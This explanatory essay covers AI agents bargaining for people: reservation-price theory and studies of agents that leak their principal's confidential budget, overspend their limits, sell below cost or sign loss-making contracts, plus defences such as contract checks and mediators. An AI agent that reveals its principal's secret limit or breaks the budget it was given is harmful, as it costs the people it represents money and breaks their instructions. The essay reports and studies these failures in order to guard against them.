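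A paired test would give better evidence about shopping agents. A tester would request the price of a product twice at the same moment, once as an identified agent and once as an ordinary visitor, and repeat this for many products. An agent could make the same comparison before a large purchase and take the lower price.

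## Agents that bargain without knowing the other side's limits

A seller that posts a price has to guess what buyers will pay. When two agents haggle, each has a reservation price, the worst price it will accept, and would benefit from knowing the other's. A buyer's agent might have instructions to pay up to $80 for a bicycle, while the seller's agent can accept $40 or more. Any price from $40 to $80 is acceptable to both, but each has a reason to hide its limit.

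In this kind of bargaining, agents lose money mainly by haggling badly, making arithmetic mistakes or giving their limits away. Most of their losses aren't adverse selection, because the seller's limit doesn't change what the item is worth to the buyer.

### The cost of secret limits

In 1983, Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analyzed a simple version of the problem. The buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and each side knows only its own figure. Both name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices.

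Both sides exaggerate to pull the midpoint their way. In the standard equilibrium, they use these rules:

- bid = ⅔ × value + $8.33
- ask = ⅔ × cost + $25

A buyer with a value of $80 bids $61.67. A seller with a cost of $40 asks $51.67, so they trade at $56.67. But a seller with a cost of $60 asks $65, so there is no deal, even though trading would have created a gain of $20. Under the two formulas, the sides trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least $25, a quarter of the whole range. They miss about 44% of the deals that would have benefited both, but these are the least valuable ones, so they lose only about 16% of the possible gains.

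Now suppose the seller can make one final offer. A seller with a cost of $40 does best by asking $70 if it doesn't know the buyer's limit. If it learns that the limit is $80, it can ask $80. The table gives average gains per meeting, including meetings that end without a deal.

| How they set the price | Buyer's limit | Meetings with a deal | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the difference | Secret | 28% | $7.03 | $7.03 |
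| Seller's final offer | Secret | 25% | $4.17 | $8.33 |
| Seller's final offer | Known to seller | 50% | $0 | $16.67 |

If the buyer's limit leaks, the two sides no longer miss deals that would benefit both, but the seller takes the entire gain. Even without the leak, the buyer would have lost something by letting the seller make the final offer.

### Missing information in a supply contract

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested language models in a negotiation between a seller that makes a product for $30 a unit and a shop that resells it for $60. The shop's average demand is equally likely to be 40 or 80 units, and only the shop knows which. The agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Apart from demand, they know everything about each other, including how much each loses by waiting.

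With strong demand, the best order is 80 units. Demand varies, so the shop expects to sell about 76 of them for $4,561. The 80 units cost $2,400 to make, which leaves about $2,161 to share. With weak demand, the best order is 40 units, which leaves about $961.

Here the seller does face adverse selection. Suppose it offers 80 units for $4,500 or 40 units for $2,100. A shop with strong demand would gain $61 from the large order but $300 from the small one, because it would sell all 40 units. It therefore chooses the small order, and the seller makes a profit of $900 instead of the $2,100 it expected from that customer.

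In the main experiment, each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with a copy of itself. Liang and Xu varied the shop's demand, which side made the first offer, and the two sides' costs of delay, which they set in four combinations. They ran each of the 16 versions 15 times per model, for 2,160 negotiations in total. The Bayesian benchmark in the table assumes that both sides bargain optimally and draw the right conclusions from each other's offers.

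| Models | Reached agreement | Average rounds | Share of possible gains | Contracts that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| All | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 6.5% |
| Bayesian benchmark | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 0.0% |

After accounting for the cost of delay, the models' share of the possible gains was 66.2%, compared with 96.4% for the benchmark. However, the prompts set that cost. Real agents can exchange offers in seconds, so a firm might lose very little from two extra rounds.

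Missing information doesn't explain most of the loss-making contracts. The shop lost money more often than the seller (5.1% of negotiations against 1.4%), even though it was better informed. In 109 of the 138 cases that Liang and Xu examined, the shop had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. For example, a shop that forgot some stock might go unsold would value 80 units at $4,800 and might pay $4,700, losing $139. Nearly all of these contracts involved GPT-4o-mini or Qwen2.5-14B, older models that don't reason before answering.

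The seller's ignorance had a clearer effect on opening offers. Sellers that moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, roughly halfway between 40 and 80. An order of 60 units wastes about $366 of the possible gains with either kind of shop. A benchmark seller opens with an offer that only a shop with strong demand will accept, so it learns something from a refusal. Proposing an average order resembles the usual mistake in the "Acquiring a Company" problem.

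### Weaker bargaining

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle with one another over consumer products. The main tests used 50 products drawn at random from a set of 100 real cars, electronic devices and homes. Both agents saw the retail price. Only the seller knew the estimated wholesale price, and only the buyer knew its budget, which ranged from 20% below wholesale to 20% above retail. All nine models are now obsolete, so the results mainly show how early agents failed.

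The table shows the average discount from the retail price in 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pairing.

| Weaker model | Discount when it bought from DeepSeek-R1 | Discount when it sold to DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% | 11.3% |

When DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, the discount was 6.1%. Every model got the same information when playing a given role, so these gaps must come from differences between the models. The weaker models also broke their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget 11.8% of the time as a buyer and sold below the wholesale price 7.9% of the time as a seller. DeepSeek-V3 did each less than 1% of the time.

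Anthropic's Project Deal used newer models and real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their agents then traded on the company's Slack for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

Anthropic ran three other markets at the same time with the same people and belongings, but no goods were exchanged in them. In the real market and one of the others, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5. In the remaining two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

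For the same item, Opus sold for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought for $2.45 less. These differences are large, since the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same person for $38. Hidden faults can't explain the gap, because the comparison uses the same items. But the agents chose their own trading partners, so Opus may have done better partly by finding more eager buyers and cheaper sellers. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

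The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of their deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which was which, 17 preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them, and 11 preferred Haiku's results. That split could easily be due to chance, but a real preference might also not show up in such a small group.

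### Agents that reveal their limits

Zhu and colleagues told their buyer agents not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but many revealed it as soon as the seller asked. Some sellers then raised their price toward the budget, even when it was above the retail price, and the buyers paid.

Buyers with the largest budgets got discounts nearly nine percentage points smaller than those with the smallest. Leaked budgets are only one possible reason. A buyer whose budget is below the retail price has to get a discount to buy at all, and buyers with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford. So a buyer with a large budget can end up paying more even if the seller never learns what that budget is.

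Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, directly measured how often agents leak their principal's limit. Seventeen open-weight models negotiated refunds, bills and private sales for a simulated principal in 1,435 test scenarios. Depending on the model, they stated the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. One agent asked an internet provider for a $165 credit, mentioned in the same message that its client would settle for $145, and got $145.

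The other side in these tests was a script that offered exactly the disclosed limit and then refused to move. A careful rule-based agent achieved 70% of the best possible gain over its limit, but one added sentence revealing the limit reduced this to zero. The drop to zero follows from how Liu wrote the script, so it is a worst case. The disclosure rates are better evidence of a real weakness, although they come from models that did little or no reasoning before each answer.

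Agents often volunteer their limits. When counterparties probed for private facts or asked about the limit, agents disclosed it only about one percentage point more often. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which trained agents to protect private information, describes similar failures in which an agent supports a legitimate request with a fact nobody asked for.

An agent's offers can also reveal its limit. Suppose an agent always closes half of the gap between its last offer and its limit, and has offered $60, $80 and $90. Each increase is half the previous one, so the remaining increases add up to $10 and the limit must be $100. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) proposes adding randomness to an agent's offers, so that agents whose principals have similar budgets make similar patterns of offers.

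*When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) found that a buyer's agent can reveal more about what a shopper will pay when it has a description of the shopper than when it has a confidential budget. In 720 simulated conversations about headphones, the agent had either a budget it was told to keep confidential or a description, such as a graduate student who studies in the library. Another model then read the conversation and guessed the most the shopper would pay. For each extra dollar in the target budget, the guess rose by an average of $1.00 with descriptions and 21 cents with confidential budgets.

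Removing personal details from the conversations afterwards hardly helped, because the agent's questions still suggested what kind of shopper it represented. But Alavi and Nozari assigned a budget to each shopper description, and Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role. Their experiment shows that one copy of a model can recognize the type of shopper another copy is portraying, but not how accurately a seller could guess a real person's budget.

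### Whether the other side takes advantage

Leaked information harms an agent only if the other side uses it, and many models have been poor at using it. In the grocery negotiations run by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the side that knew the other's limit got the smaller share. The uninformed agents opened with prices beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials because they didn't know where it was. The informed agents opened more modestly and made bigger concessions. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that models can read the other side's preferences accurately without getting better deals.

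This weakness may not last. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its profit as a seller that knew the buyer's limit. In one version, untrained buyers paid an average price above their limit, so they lost money.

The rules of the negotiation also affect how the gains are split. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models under different levels of disclosure. In the shortest negotiations, one side made a single offer and the other could only accept or refuse. GPT-5.1 sellers that made the offer got 68.8% of the gains when both sides knew only that a profitable deal existed, and 97.3% when both sides knew both limits. The second figure is close to the 100% that theory predicts.

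When the agents could exchange up to six messages, GPT-5.1's share of the gains as the opening seller fell to 74.5%. Grok 4.7 still took 98.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5 divided the gains almost evenly. A principal therefore can't tell how much a leak will cost without knowing which model is on the other side and which side moves last.

### Keeping the limit from the agent

An agent can't reveal a limit it doesn't know. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) uses a setup in which only the user knows the limit, and the agent has to ask for guidance before it makes or accepts an offer. This gives the user more work, which defeats part of the purpose of having an agent.

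The principal could instead give the agent a lower limit. Suppose an item is worth $80 to the buyer, and the seller's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. If the agent has a limit of m and the seller discovers it, the seller asks for m whenever its cost is lower. The buyer then gains 80 − m with probability m/100. The best limit is $40, for an average gain of $16, compared with nothing if the agent leaks the true limit. But the buyer cannot trade with sellers whose costs are between $40 and $80, and if the principal raises the limit later, sellers will learn to wait.

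A fixed offer achieves the same result without haggling. An agent that offers $40 once and then leaves has no limit to reveal and makes no concessions for the seller to study. Agents can also exchange offers without conversation. When Liang and Xu allowed only numbers, the agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of possible gains realized fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. These losses may be worth accepting to prevent verbal leaks.

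Telling the agent to be discreet seems less dependable. Liu tried this with Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of the agent's duties did not significantly change how often it got the right outcome without a breach. Instructions from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a benchmark that includes hiding a car seller's $12,000 minimum from a buyer who asks for it, reduced breaches. But they also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%.

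### Price checks and competing sellers

Ordinary code can check a contract before the agent signs it. A profit check would have stopped the loss-making supply contracts, and a comparison with the retail price would have caught the overpayments in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Neither check would ensure a fair share of the gains. In Liu's tests, code that blocked unauthorized agreements removed nearly all of them but didn't prevent leaks, because it didn't check the agent's messages.

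Competition can protect a buyer even after sellers learn its limit. Suppose two sellers, with costs of $40 and $50, both know that the buyer would pay up to $80. If they undercut each other, the lower-cost seller wins at just under $50, and the buyer gains about $30. But the buyer's agent has to collect both offers, and the agents in Magentic Marketplace often accepted the first one they received.

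Competition also works less well when everyone's limits are public. Erdogan and colleagues ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. When Claude Opus 5.5 agents knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked, they achieved 94.6% of the possible gains. When they knew everyone's exact limits, sellers asked for more and buyers offered less. Fewer of them traded as a result, and the agents achieved 64.1% of the possible gains.

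A neutral mediator could use each side's limits without revealing them to the other. In tests with four models, Erdogan and colleagues gave a mediator both sides' exact valuations of the goods they were swapping, and it proposed trades that came close to the maximum total gain. Both principals would have to trust the mediator with this information.

### Disclosing which model acts for whom

People can't correct for a weak agent if they don't know they have one. A rule could require platforms to tell each principal which model is acting for them and how well it bargains. But a single ranking could be misleading. When Liang and Xu had Qwen3-Max bargain with a copy of itself, the buyer got 91% of the gains. When Qwen3-Max sold to flagship models from OpenAI and Google, it kept only 27%. So a useful score would have to cover both roles and several opponents.

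Showing the label to the other side would also let sellers see which buyers have weak agents. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both were Opus, though the items weren't the same. Sellers with overpriced or faulty goods would have the most reason to approach buyers with weak agents. The difference in bargaining skill would then lead to adverse selection, with weak agents receiving worse offers than the market average.
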